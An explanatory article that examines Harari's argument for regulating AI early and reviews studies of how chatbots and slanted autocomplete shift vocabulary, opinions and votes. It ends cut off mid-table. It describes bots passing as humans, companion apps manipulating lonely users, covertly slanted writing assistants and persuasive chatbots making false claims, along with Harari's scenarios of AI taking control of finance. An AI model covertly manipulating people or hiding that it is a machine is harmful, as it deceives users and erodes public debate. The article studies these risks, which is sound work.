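# "Regulate AI before it regulates us": how AI could shape human decisions, and whether that justifies early rules

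## The argument, where it came from, and its five premises

"Regulate AI before it regulates us" is a demand that the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari made in April 2023, near the end of an essay for the British weekly *The Economist*. The argument behind it is that artificial intelligence (AI) now produces language well enough to change how people talk, think and choose, and democracies make their laws by talking. On this argument, a democracy that leaves AI unregulated for too long may lose the ability to regulate it.

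Harari made the case twice that spring, in the essay *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization* and in *AI And The Future Of Humanity*, a talk at the Frontiers Forum, a conference on the ecological crisis. Long passages of the two are nearly identical, but they differ on one step of the argument, the one that makes the matter urgent.

### How the argument runs

Harari begins by arguing that people use language to create their institutions. They made human rights, which are not found in DNA, by telling stories and writing laws. Money also depends on language, because it has value only when people believe what bankers and finance ministers tell them about it. More than 90% of it, he says, is just information in computers. If he is right, skill with words gives influence over law, money, religion and politics all at once, which is why he calls language the "operating system"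 of human culture.

Until recently only people had that skill. A printing press could only copy what people had written. Chatbots such as ChatGPT can write, and Harari expects them to imitate human work at first and then to produce stories, laws and scriptures unlike anything people have made. He told the Frontiers audience that none of this requires a conscious machine or a robot that can find its way around a house.

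Harari then describes how such a system could influence individuals. Someone may spend an evening arguing online about abortion or the war in Ukraine with what she takes to be another person. If it is a bot, her effort is wasted, because it has no vote and no convictions to change. The bot, however, can use what she writes to improve its next message. Harari argues that intimacy would make bots more persuasive. His example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost his job after claiming in June 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. If a chatbot can lead a man to risk a lucrative job, Harari asks, what else could it lead people to do? The example is weaker evidence than he suggests, because Lemoine was one man who worked on the system, and his case doesn't show how often people form such attachments or whether anybody could produce them on purpose.

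People may also come to rely on a single AI adviser for everything, even without an emotional tie to it. They would stop searching the web, reading newspapers or looking at advertisements, because the adviser would tell them what is new and what to buy. Harari adds in the talk that great power would then go to AI, or to "the people and companies that control the new AI oracles".

The essay's reason for acting quickly is that AI can make more powerful AI, whereas a nuclear weapon cannot invent a better one. In the talk, Harari gives this reason and adds a second. Democracy is a conversation, he says, and conversations depend on language. If AI wrecks public conversation first, it will be too late to make rules democratically: "how can you regulate something democratically if you can't hold a conversation about it?" He allows that an authoritarian government might still manage to regulate AI,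 so he is not claiming that regulation would become impossible.

This second reason distinguishes the argument from the usual complaint that law is slow and technology is fast. On Harari's account, AI would damage the process by which a society notices and responds to the harm AI causes. A factory that poisons a river, by contrast, does not make voters less able to discuss the problem.

His evidence that this can happen is social media. He says that its primitive algorithms, which only chose which human posts people saw, were enough to polarise societies, and that Americans can no longer agree on who won their last election. But he offers no study showing that the algorithms caused this, and political parties, broadcasters and old grievances are obvious rival explanations. The talk makes the erosion of public debate conceivable but does not establish that it has occurred or how far it would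 go with chatbots.

### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Harari moves freely between saying that AI will influence people, change their minds and manipulate them. These are different claims, and it is important to distinguish them.

Influence is the broadest term, covering any change that an AI system's output makes in what people say, believe or do, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, if a phone suggests "Sounds great!" as a reply to an invitation, and the user taps it when she would otherwise have written something less enthusiastic, the suggestion has influenced her without any argument or lie.

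Persuasion is influence through arguments or information that the person can inspect and reject. For example, a man choosing between two cars asks a chatbot about running costs. It gives him fuel consumption and insurance figures for both, he checks them, and he buys the car that is cheaper to run.

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, bypassing their judgement, or exploiting weaknesses in it. For example, a companion app manipulates a lonely user if it answers his goodbye with a message about how sad it will be without him, so that he stays and keeps paying.

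Persuasion and manipulation are not always easy to tell apart. A chatbot could make only true statements about a candidate and leave out every one in her favour. The reader can check each statement but has no way to tell what is missing. Harari's bot that argues about abortion is hard to classify for a different reason. As he describes it, the bot may use nothing but arguments, which people can inspect, but the person it argues with is deceived into thinking she is talking to a fellow citizen. This helps explain why the first rule he asked for was that AI must disclose that it is AI.

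### Two meanings of "regulates us"

"Regulates us" in the slogan could mean two things. AI might influence what people notice and want, as advertising does, while leaving them free to ignore it. Or it might regulate them more literally, by setting rules and applying them. Scepticism and better information offer some protection against influence, but not much against decisions. When a bank's software turns down a loan application, the applicant does not get the loan, however sceptical she is about software.

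Harari's 2023 texts are mostly about influence. The literal sense of "regulates us" appears only in passing, when he lists drafting bills and finding weaknesses in legal agreements among AI's new abilities. That sense is older than the chatbots and has roots in writing on technology from long before his essay.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *Science* in 1960 that a machine may act too fast for its operators to step in before the harm is done, so they should be sure before they start it that the purpose they gave it is the one they want. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, took up the theme of technology out of control in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the technical means they already have. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar, argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999)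 that software regulates behaviour alongside law, social norms and markets. For example, a website can keep strangers out by requiring a password, without a law or the police. In Lessig's account, people write this code and can change it.

Before Harari's slogan, Wiener had already argued for acting early, and Lessig had argued that software regulates people. Harari added the idea that a machine might influence the public debate through which people would correct it.

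The slogan also leaves unclear who would be regulating us. If a shop instructs its chatbot to recommend the shop's own brand, the shop is influencing customers through the chatbot. But if a developer trains a chatbot to please its users and it ends up agreeing with their mistakes, which nobody at the company wanted, the influence comes from the system, even though the system need not intend anything. In a conversation that The Singju Post transcribed, the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin asked Harari whether people would misuse AI or AI would misuse itself. "Initially, it will be the people," Harari answered, and later, without care, the AI. The remedy depends on the source of the influence. There are already legal ways to deal with a company that deceives its customers or a state that spreads propaganda, though they are sometimes used badly. Unintended behaviour in a system calls for tests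 of the system. Giving a government more control over AI does little to help where the government is the manipulator.

### The five premises

With those distinctions in hand, the argument comes apart into five claims:

1. Influence premise: AI systems can change how many people communicate, think and choose.
2. Rule-setting premise: AI systems may come to set rules for people, or to set and change the rules that govern AI.
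3. Erosion premise: AI influence can reduce a society's capacity to regulate AI, meaning its ability to notice a problem with AI, agree on a rule, pass it and enforce it.
4. Window premise: effective rules are possible now and will be harder or impossible to make later.
5. Remedy premise: rules available now would reduce the danger at an acceptable cost.

The conclusion is that governments should adopt binding rules on AI before anyone has shown that the harm occurs at scale, an approach called early governance.

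Three independent reasons support the Window premise, so refuting one leaves the other two intact. The first, from Influence and Erosion together, is that people will find it harder to agree on rules once AI has spoiled their debates. The second, from Rule-setting, is that an institution that already runs on AI decisions will find it hard to take them back. The third is the claim that AI speeds up its own development. The argument needs both the Window and Remedy premises. If rules will be just as easy to make in ten years, or if the rules on offer now would do no good, the conclusion does not follow.

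The argument also moves from what AI can or may do, in the first three premises, to what will happen, in the fourth. Harari makes the same move in his talk, where he says that AI "could" destroy public conversation and, a few sentences later, that it "will" be too late to act democratically for those who wait. To justify this step, a defender needs either evidence that the erosion is likely or a principle that a serious enough possibility justifies action on its own. Harari seems to rely on the principle, since he compares AI with nuclear weapons and untested medicines.

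Each objection to the slogan challenges only one or two of its premises, though it often sounds like an objection to the whole. A reply to Harari on Econlib, an economics website, argues that AI is unlikely to come near the human mind. The human mind and culture took a few hundred thousand years to develop together, according to the economist Friedrich Hayek, and training the model behind the ChatGPT of 2023 may already have cost $100 million. If the reply is right, it weakens the Rule-setting premise and the part of the Window premise that depends on speed. It does little to weaken the Influence premise, because a chatbot can flatter people without having a mind like theirs.

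Experiments showing that chatbots change few votes, or that the effect soon fades, would count directly against the Influence premise. The objection that AI only writes drafts while officials still decide contradicts the Rule-setting premise, and whether it holds depends on how closely officials read the drafts.

One of the better objections to Erosion comes from Harari himself. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he argues that dictatorships are far more vulnerable to takeover by an algorithm than democracies are. An AI system that learned to manipulate an American president would still face Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the press and large companies. This seems to conflict with his 2023 warning that unregulated AI would favour autocrats. The two claims are compatible if they concern different dangers. A flood of false messages does more harm where politics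 depends on open debate, while an AI could more easily take over a government that one man controls. But the institutions that would resist an AI takeover can also resist the slower damage to debate, because courts and legislatures can act on testimony and records even when public debate has broken down. Harari's urgent step leaves these institutions out.

A more familiar objection to the Window premise is that people said similar things about steam engines and aeroplanes and then adapted. Another is that regulators should wait for evidence of harm. Harari answered the first at the CogX Festival in London in September 2023, according to Taylor (2023), in *‘Sapiens' author says AI is an alien threat*. He conceded that things had turned out all right "in the end", but said this took a century or more of failed experiments, among which he counted imperialism, communism and Nazism. His history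 shows that adapting late can do terrible harm, but he did not say whether earlier rules would have prevented any of those disasters.

An audience member was the first to challenge the Remedy premise, minutes after the Frontiers talk, pointing out that people can train AI in a basement but can't build a nuclear reactor there. Harari replied that the most powerful systems need so much money and computing power that only a few corporations and governments can build them. He admitted that an arms race makes global rules very difficult, and instead proposed measures that a country could adopt alone. Other people dispute the same premise because they fear that regulation will give too much power to governments or to the companies best able to comply.

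### From false intimacy to systems nobody understands

After 2023, Harari put more emphasis on AI's ability to make decisions. His book *Nexus* (2024) is a history of information networks and how they distribute power. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, a Noema interview about the book, he describes AI as an alien agent, where others see a tool. This shift matters to the argument because a tool that people control could satisfy the Influence premise, but the Rule-setting premise requires systems whose individual decisions no person dictates.

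By August 2026, when he spoke to *The Economist* again, his main example was finance. ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026), a Russian translation of the interview, gives his reasoning. People have invented ever more complicated financial instruments, from gold coins to bonds, and few now understand the whole system. AI handles such complexity easily, so people will hand over more and more financial decisions, and AI will devise instruments that no human can follow. In a future crash, a president's advisers would not know why the market had fallen or why the AI recommended a particular response. Antena 3's *Autorul „Sapiens” crede că AI va primi controlul sistemului financiar mondial* reports that he made a similar point about war, where humans still pull the trigger but AI increasingly selects the targets.

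Harari compares people in this position to cows, whose lives and deaths depend on bond markets they know nothing about. "In 10 years, we could be the cows," he said on a podcast quoted in Plant Based News' *Artificial Intelligence*. This is a second way people could lose control, and it doesn't require lies or fake friendship. A parliament could hold an excellent debate and still be unable to write a sensible rule for a market that neither its members nor their experts understood. If Harari is right about finance, the Window premise could therefore be true even in a country with healthy public debate. The weak point is the assumption that people will keep delegating after they stop understanding. A regulator can refuse to license a financial product that nobody can explain, and the example doesn't show why it wouldn't.

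The August interview was partly a reply to Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI. Musk had told the same magazine in July that humans would "no longer be in charge of the world in 10 years" and that he saw no way to stop the momentum, according to IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'*. InternetUA's *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026) reports that Harari found it quite likely, on present trends, that AI would surpass people within the decade and so take control. He rejected the claim that this was inevitable, and he thinks that claim relieves the heads of AI companies of responsibility for what they build.

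The argument depends on his claim that the loss of control is not inevitable, even though that claim can seem to soften the message. If the loss were certain, no rule available now would reduce the danger, so the Remedy premise would be false and early regulation would be pointless.

Harari's position in 2026 was clearer than the one he took in 2023. Answering questions after the Frontiers talk in 2023, he said that "Nobody knows how to pull the plug anymore", which was untrue of the chatbots of the day, since the companies running them could alter or withdraw them at will. The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) quotes him telling a London audience on 5 October 2026 that "Right now, we are still in control". He said there that he did not want to stop AI development and favoured using existing systems in medicine and transport, but he opposed the race to superintelligence,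 meaning AI far more capable than people. In 2023 he had opposed hasty release to the public and had accepted that research would continue. To support the new position, he argued that no less intelligent being has ever controlled a more intelligent one, and that chickens do not control humans. The comparison leaves out that people design and train AI systems, though that may not be enough to keep them under control.

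He also spoke with Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, in a conversation published on 18 November 2026 as The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026). The two men had recorded it in London in August, according to *Distrugerea omenirii de către AI va veni fără a ucide*, a Romanian news report, so it does not show a later stage of his thinking. His greatest fear was again that humans would no longer understand finance, government and science, while cities and businesses carried on much as usual.

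On several of these occasions, Harari either estimated how much time remained or declined to. The calendar years in the table are the year in which he spoke plus his estimate.

| When he spoke | What he was estimating | His figure | Calendar year | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | How long humans stay "in the driver's seat" | 5, 10 or 30 years | 2028, 2033 or 2053 | Taylor |
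| August 2026, to *The Economist* | When AI takes over if the present race continues | 10 years | 2036 | ИноСМИ |
| August 2026, with Suleyman | When AI-built systems pass beyond human understanding | 5, 10 or 20 years | 2031, 2036 or 2046 | *Distrugerea omenirii de către AI va veni fără a ucide* |
| 5 October 2026 | How much time there is to act | "Nobody has any idea" | none | The Nerve |

Harari's estimates have changed less than the tone of the interviews might suggest. His middle estimate in 2023 was 2033, and his estimate in August 2026 was 2036. His latest date moved from 2053 to 2046, but he was not estimating the same thing each time, so these comparisons are loose. cnyes' *尤瓦爾· 赫拉利:我們正在主動把鑰匙交給AI*, a column that draws on clips and press reports of the *Economist* interview, also attributes to him a warning that the world may cross critical thresholds by 2028.

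None of these numbers comes with a model or a data series, and in 2023 he introduced his own with "I don't know how many". They give the Window premise little support, because a date doesn't explain why rules would become harder to make. The October answer is easier to defend. Someone who already believes the window is closing can treat not knowing the date as a reason to hurry, but the answer gives no reason to believe that there is a window.

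## How AI changes what people write and how they tell who is speaking

The Influence premise is about how people communicate, think and choose. Communication is the easiest of these to measure, because people leave so much of it on record. Since ChatGPT was released in November 2022, researchers have counted words in scientific papers and podcasts to see whether its typical wording is showing up in human language.

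### How a model's habits spread

A language model learns from a huge body of text which words tend to follow which, so its word use starts out close to average. Its developer then trains it further to produce the kind of answer the company wants, which makes it use some words more often than people do. Early ChatGPT models were notorious for overusing "delve". Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, measured this effect by having models polish thousands of abstracts, emails and student essays from before ChatGPT and comparing the word counts before and after. "Delve" ranked at or near the top of the words the models favored, and "showcase" and "intricacies" also ranked high.

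A model's verbal habits can spread to people in two ways. A writer may accept a suggestion or paste in a paragraph, so the model's words appear under her name. Or someone who has read enough model-written text may start using the same words unprompted. The evidence for the first route is much stronger.

### Scientific papers

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) adapted a method from COVID studies that compared actual deaths with the number predicted from earlier years. They used each word's trend in 2021 and 2022 to predict how often it would appear in 2024, drawing on a set of 15.1 million biomedical abstracts. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as predicted. The share of abstracts containing "potential", a much more common word, was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted. Earlier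 surges had come from new subjects, such as "ebola" in 2015 and "zika" in 2017, but the 2024 surge consisted almost entirely of style words, mostly verbs and adjectives, which a new disease would not explain. Kobak and colleagues concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts.

That figure is a floor, because the count misses any abstract that a model edited without adding a telltale word. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tried to turn the floor into an estimate, using nearly 1.2 million full papers. Their reasoning is easiest to follow with a single word. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, when the trend before ChatGPT predicted 33%. The gap is 17 points. But a third of abstracts would have contained "these" anyway, and AI editing cannot show up in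 those, so they divide the gap by the share of abstracts in which it could:

share with AI help ≥ (observed − predicted) / (1 − predicted) = 0.17 / 0.67 ≈ 25%

This is still a minimum, because it assumes that every AI-edited abstract contains "these". Counting papers that contain any one of a large set of such words makes that assumption nearly true, so the minimum approaches the real figure. On simulated data, the method came within two percentage points of the right answer. On the real papers, it gave 52% for 2024 and 89% for December 2025.

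The 89% is the share of papers in which a model affected any part of the text, not the share that AI wrote. Among random 255-word passages, the share was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. The estimate also assumes that human language use would have followed a linear trend for three years. If scientists have begun to write like ChatGPT without its help, the method counts them as users. Holzwarth and colleagues think this effect is small, citing a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents used AI for help with writing.

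In their data, writing also becomes more alike across countries. Before 2023, papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers used these style words much less than papers from English-speaking countries. By 2025 the two groups used them almost equally. Many of the scientists concerned would probably welcome this. A biologist in Seoul, for example, may not mind losing the features of her English that marked her as a foreigner.

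### Unscripted speech

Speech is a better test than papers of whether people have absorbed the new words, since an author can paste "delve" into a paper without making it part of her vocabulary. In *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found words such as "significant" becoming more common in talks at machine-learning conferences as well as in abstracts, but speakers often prepare such talks in writing. Yakura and colleagues therefore collected English-language podcast episodes up to April 2026 and used a classifier to keep the 824,634 that sounded unscripted.

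The researchers compared each word that ChatGPT favours with a blend of words that it doesn't favour and that had followed the same trend before its release. In science and technology podcasts, 13 to 18 months after the release, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above the comparison (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The rise was 32% in education podcasts and 31% in business ones, though the education result fell just short of statistical significance. It was only 9% in a sample covering all subjects, and in sports podcasts the word became slightly less common.

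"Delve" is one of several words that became more common. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 rose in use, but only 13 of those increases were clearly distinguishable from noise. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer.

Use of "delve" then fell. By the last six months of the data it was 15% below its comparison in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in the general sample. The press and social media had made the word well known as a sign of AI, and OpenAI's later models had largely stopped overusing it. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" has stayed elevated, perhaps because fewer people recognise them as signs of AI.

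The podcasts cannot show that any particular speaker got a word from a chatbot, so the same researchers ran an experiment. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". The players then spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles before describing new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 players noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

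People do this with each other too, and the effect was about as large as in studies of human conversation. The difference is that so many people now talk to the same few AI systems. The experiment lasted only one session, so it doesn't show whether participants kept saying "mug" afterward.

### Whose style the suggestions carry

Copying a model's writing habits matters more if those habits favour some cultures over others. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) describes an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote short English texts about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking their boss for leave. Some wrote without AI, and others saw autocomplete suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Although nobody had told the model to favour America, the first food it suggested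 was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

The researchers scored the similarity of the texts, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Some increase was almost inevitable, since GPT-4o supplied about half of the characters in the Indian texts and two-fifths of those in the American ones. With AI, Indians wrote more like Americans who didn't use it. This shift was larger than the reverse one, though both were small. A classifier that guessed the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time without AI and 83.5% with it. For the emails alone, which had no cultural references such as biryani or Diwali, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

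AI suggestions did not remove significantly more grammatical errors from the Indian texts than from the American ones, so corrected grammar does not explain the result. The change is visible in what participants wrote: one without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family at Diwali, while another with AI wrote of "happiness and warmth".

This is the best evidence so far that a model can pull one culture's writing towards another's, but the study is small. Its significance tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, even though each text appears in dozens of pairs, so the very low p-values overstate the certainty of the results. Vocabulary within the Indian texts also became more varied with AI, reaching the American level, so a tool can widen each writer's vocabulary while making the writers as a group more alike.

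### Suggestions that carry an opinion

Suggestions that favour pizza do little harm, but suggestions could favour one side of a political question in the same way. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two had an assistant built on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. Hidden instructions told one group's assistant to argue that social media was good and the other's to argue that it was bad.

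Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Convenience explains some of this, since people who finished quickly shifted most, but those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences shifted too. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, against 35% of those who had written alone. This is a small difference by the usual conventions, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The control group had no assistant, so a comparison with it cannot separate the effect of the slant from the effect of having any assistant. But the two assistants shifted writers in opposite directions, so the slant must account for much of the effect.

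Few participants noticed. When the assistant agreed with them, only 10% thought its suggestions unbalanced, and when it disagreed, 30% did.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral student at Cornell University, and colleagues including Jakesch then published two more experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardised tests in education. Those who saw AI suggestions in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that view, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Even the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. Another group, who read the same arguments as a list before writing, shifted less.

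In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, to rule out the possibility that the groups had differed from the start. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Participants' opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, while the control group's did not move. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift, which surprised Williams-Ceci, because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation. The result suggests that telling people about AI may not protect them from its influence, although a warning about bias is different from a label on a machine-written message.

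Naaman calls the effect "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News Explores' *Sneaky*. Whether it is manipulation depends on how it works, which the experiments were not designed to establish. Participants could read every suggestion, and some may simply have been convinced by a good argument for standardised tests, which would be persuasion rather than manipulation. But arguments alone would not explain why the list changed opinions less than the suggestions did. Williams-Ceci mentions several possible causes, including that people infer what they believe from what they have just written. If so, the suggestions work partly by bypassing people's judgement, and "manipulation" is a fair word.

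These experiments show what an assistant can do when someone has set it up to favor one side of an issue. They don't show that the assistants in ordinary email programs favor a side on the death penalty, or that they would favor the same side for every user. They also didn't measure whether the shift lasts. It could fade within days or build up over years of use.

### Telling a person from a machine

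In all these cases the writer knows that a machine is making suggestions, but the reader of the finished text usually doesn't. In a conversation, one party may not know that the other is a machine.

The classic measure of whether people can tell a machine from a human is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the human. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported this result for an earlier model in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), and made the claim more generally in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Models have improved a good deal since then, and there is little reason to think they have become worse at passing for human.

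The interrogator in a Turing test knows that one of the two conversation partners is a machine and is trying to identify it. People arguing about abortion online probably aren't looking for a machine, which makes them easier to fool. But the machine in the test is set up to pass as human, and most commercial chatbots are not, which makes them easier to recognize. The test results therefore support the claim that Harari's bot could fool the woman it argues with, but they don't measure how many such bots exist or how often people meet one.

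Researchers can use word counts to estimate how many papers show signs of AI use, but those counts cannot identify whether AI was used in an individual abstract. Holzwarth and colleagues add that studies have repeatedly found AI-detection software to be inaccurate. Much of this writing also cannot be clearly attributed to either a person or a machine. If an Indian participant chose the subject, typed half the characters and accepted the AI's suggestions for the rest, both wrote the text. A disclosure rule that requires a yes-or-no answer would need to specify how to classify such text.

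### From shared words to shared thoughts

The word counts are evidence that people are starting to sound like ChatGPT, but they don't show that people are starting to think like it. A podcaster who says "delve into" where she used to say "explore" means the same thing, and two people can use identical vocabulary to argue for opposite policies. Holzwarth and colleagues mention the concern that dependence on these models could make reasoning more uniform, but their own data are about words. The texts about Diwali come closer to showing a change in thinking, since they lost content as well as style, but leaving the goddess out of a 50-word text doesn't mean the writer has forgotten her.

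The writing-assistant experiments give better grounds for concern, because they measured opinions directly. They show that a suggestion can shift what people report believing, at least for a few minutes, but not that opinions become more alike across a population. For that to happen, many people would have to use assistants that favor the same side of the same question, and the effect would have to last despite everything else they read and hear.

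Earlier technologies have also made language more uniform. Spell-checkers standardized spelling, but they act on words the writer has already chosen, whereas an autocomplete tool proposes the next clause and sometimes the next argument. Broadcasting, a comparison Yakura and colleagues also make, is closer because a few sources address millions of people, who do not address each other. They also simulate a well-connected source spreading a word even to people who never hear from it directly, though this illustrates the idea and is not evidence that it has happened.

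Chatbots may be harder to resist than broadcasters in one respect. A critic could quote what the evening news told everyone, but a chatbot privately gives each user different sentences, so a slant becomes visible only when somebody compares thousands of them. Researchers spotted the rise of "delve" this way. Speakers and OpenAI dropped the word within about two years of ChatGPT's release, without any law, which shows that such influence can fade. But "delve" was odd enough for anyone to learn to notice. In the experiments with slanted assistants, most people did not notice the slant, and the views of those who had been warned about it shifted just as much.

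## How far conversations with AI change beliefs and votes

The slanted writing assistants shifted opinions without openly arguing. A chatbot can also argue openly and answer objections as they come up, and since 2024 researchers have tested this on tens of thousands of people. Their trials are the best-measured evidence for the Influence premise, but most participants were paid volunteers in conversations that a researcher had set up.

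### How a persuasion trial works

Nearly all of these trials follow the same plan. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them either to a group that chats with an AI instructed to persuade them, or to a control group that chats about something uncontroversial or doesn't chat at all. Afterwards, participants rate the statement again. Some researchers also contact them weeks or months later to see whether the change has lasted.

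The effect is the difference in average agreement between the groups after the chat. If both groups start at 45, and people who talked to the persuader end at 57 while the control group ends at 47, the effect is 10 points. The control group's 2-point rise could come from the news or from answering the same question twice, and the comparison removes it.

An average effect of 4 points may come from everyone shifting by about 4 points or from a tenth of people shifting by 40, so it isn't the share of people who changed their minds. Scale points also don't convert directly into votes. On a scale from 0 for Donald Trump to 100 for Kamala Harris, a voter who goes from 20 to 24 still votes for Trump, and only people just short of the midpoint cross it. If voters were spread evenly along the scale, a 4-point shift would carry about 4% of them across, but fewer would cross in a polarised country because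 most voters are near the ends.

A shift of a few percentage points is still large by the standards of political campaigns. In a *Nature* commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 AI models argue with British adults about 707 political issues in more than 91,000 conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average. The participant count is 76,977 in the preprint but 42,357 in a summary of the version *Science* published later that year, perhaps because many people took part more than once.

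Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than many people had feared. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with an extra 1.6 points of persuasion. What developers do to a model after this initial training can matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 3.5 points more than its August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size.

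The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the effect of the open models, which anyone can download. The effect of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. A group that can't afford to train a large model could therefore still build a persuasive chatbot.

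Personalisation, which figures in many warnings about AI propaganda, added only 0.4 points. The researchers gave models different combinations of a participant's age, gender, party and own account of their views, and none added more than a point. This is evidence against the fear that AI could sway voters by tailoring messages to each person's hidden weaknesses. It is weaker evidence against Harari's worry about intimacy, because the models had facts about the participants but no relationship with them.

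Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted opinions the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to recast the argument in terms of the listener's moral values did worse than those told only to persuade. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points.

However, the claims were often wrong. Another model fact-checked them and rated 81% accurate, and human checkers validated a sample of its ratings. The March 2025 GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use information. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining every effective technique would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start, while getting about 30% of its claims wrong.

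The evidence suggests that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly. A campaign that cared only about winning would therefore have little reason to lie on purpose or to spend money on making its claims accurate.

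The association between claims and persuasion may depend on which models researchers test. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same information prompt to four models in August 2025. The prompt made almost no difference to how persuasive Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was, and it made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive.

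Researchers also disagree about whether conversation adds anything. In the *Science* trials, chatting with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly better than one generic message. Single messages do have some effect. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments with 4,829 people that AI-written texts changed attitudes, even on polarised policies such as an assault weapons ban.

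### Candidates in three countries

Most people have thought more about whom they want as president than about any one policy, so changing their minds about candidates is a harder test. Hause Lin and colleagues tried this in a study published in *Nature* in December 2025. Before the 2024 US election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot arguing for Harris or for Trump. The researchers later repeated the experiment around the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland.

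In the United States, support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on the 100-point scale, according to Vargiu and Nai. Many news reports give a larger figure, which covers only likely Trump voters. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot shifted these voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes, roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

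In Canada and Poland the chatbots shifted opposing voters by up to 10 points. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told AFP that "roughly one in 10 respondents in Canada and Poland switched" when researchers asked how they would vote that day, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). Americans were harder to shift, perhaps because they had spent years hearing about Trump. The effect was also large in Massachusetts, where a chatbot argued about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Few voters would have had firm views on that subject.

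Rand told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect", though bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect didn't depend on hiding the chatbot's purpose. The chatbots had instructions to stick to facts, but in every country those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

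### Debate champions and canvassers

If skilled people could persuade as well as AI, AI would make persuasion cheaper but not stronger. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the two in 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. In the first three of the four experiments, each conversation was about one of ten British policy questions, and the human debaters chose the questions they thought they could argue best.

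| Persuader | Number of persuaders | Preparation | Shift above control, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | none | 4.7 |
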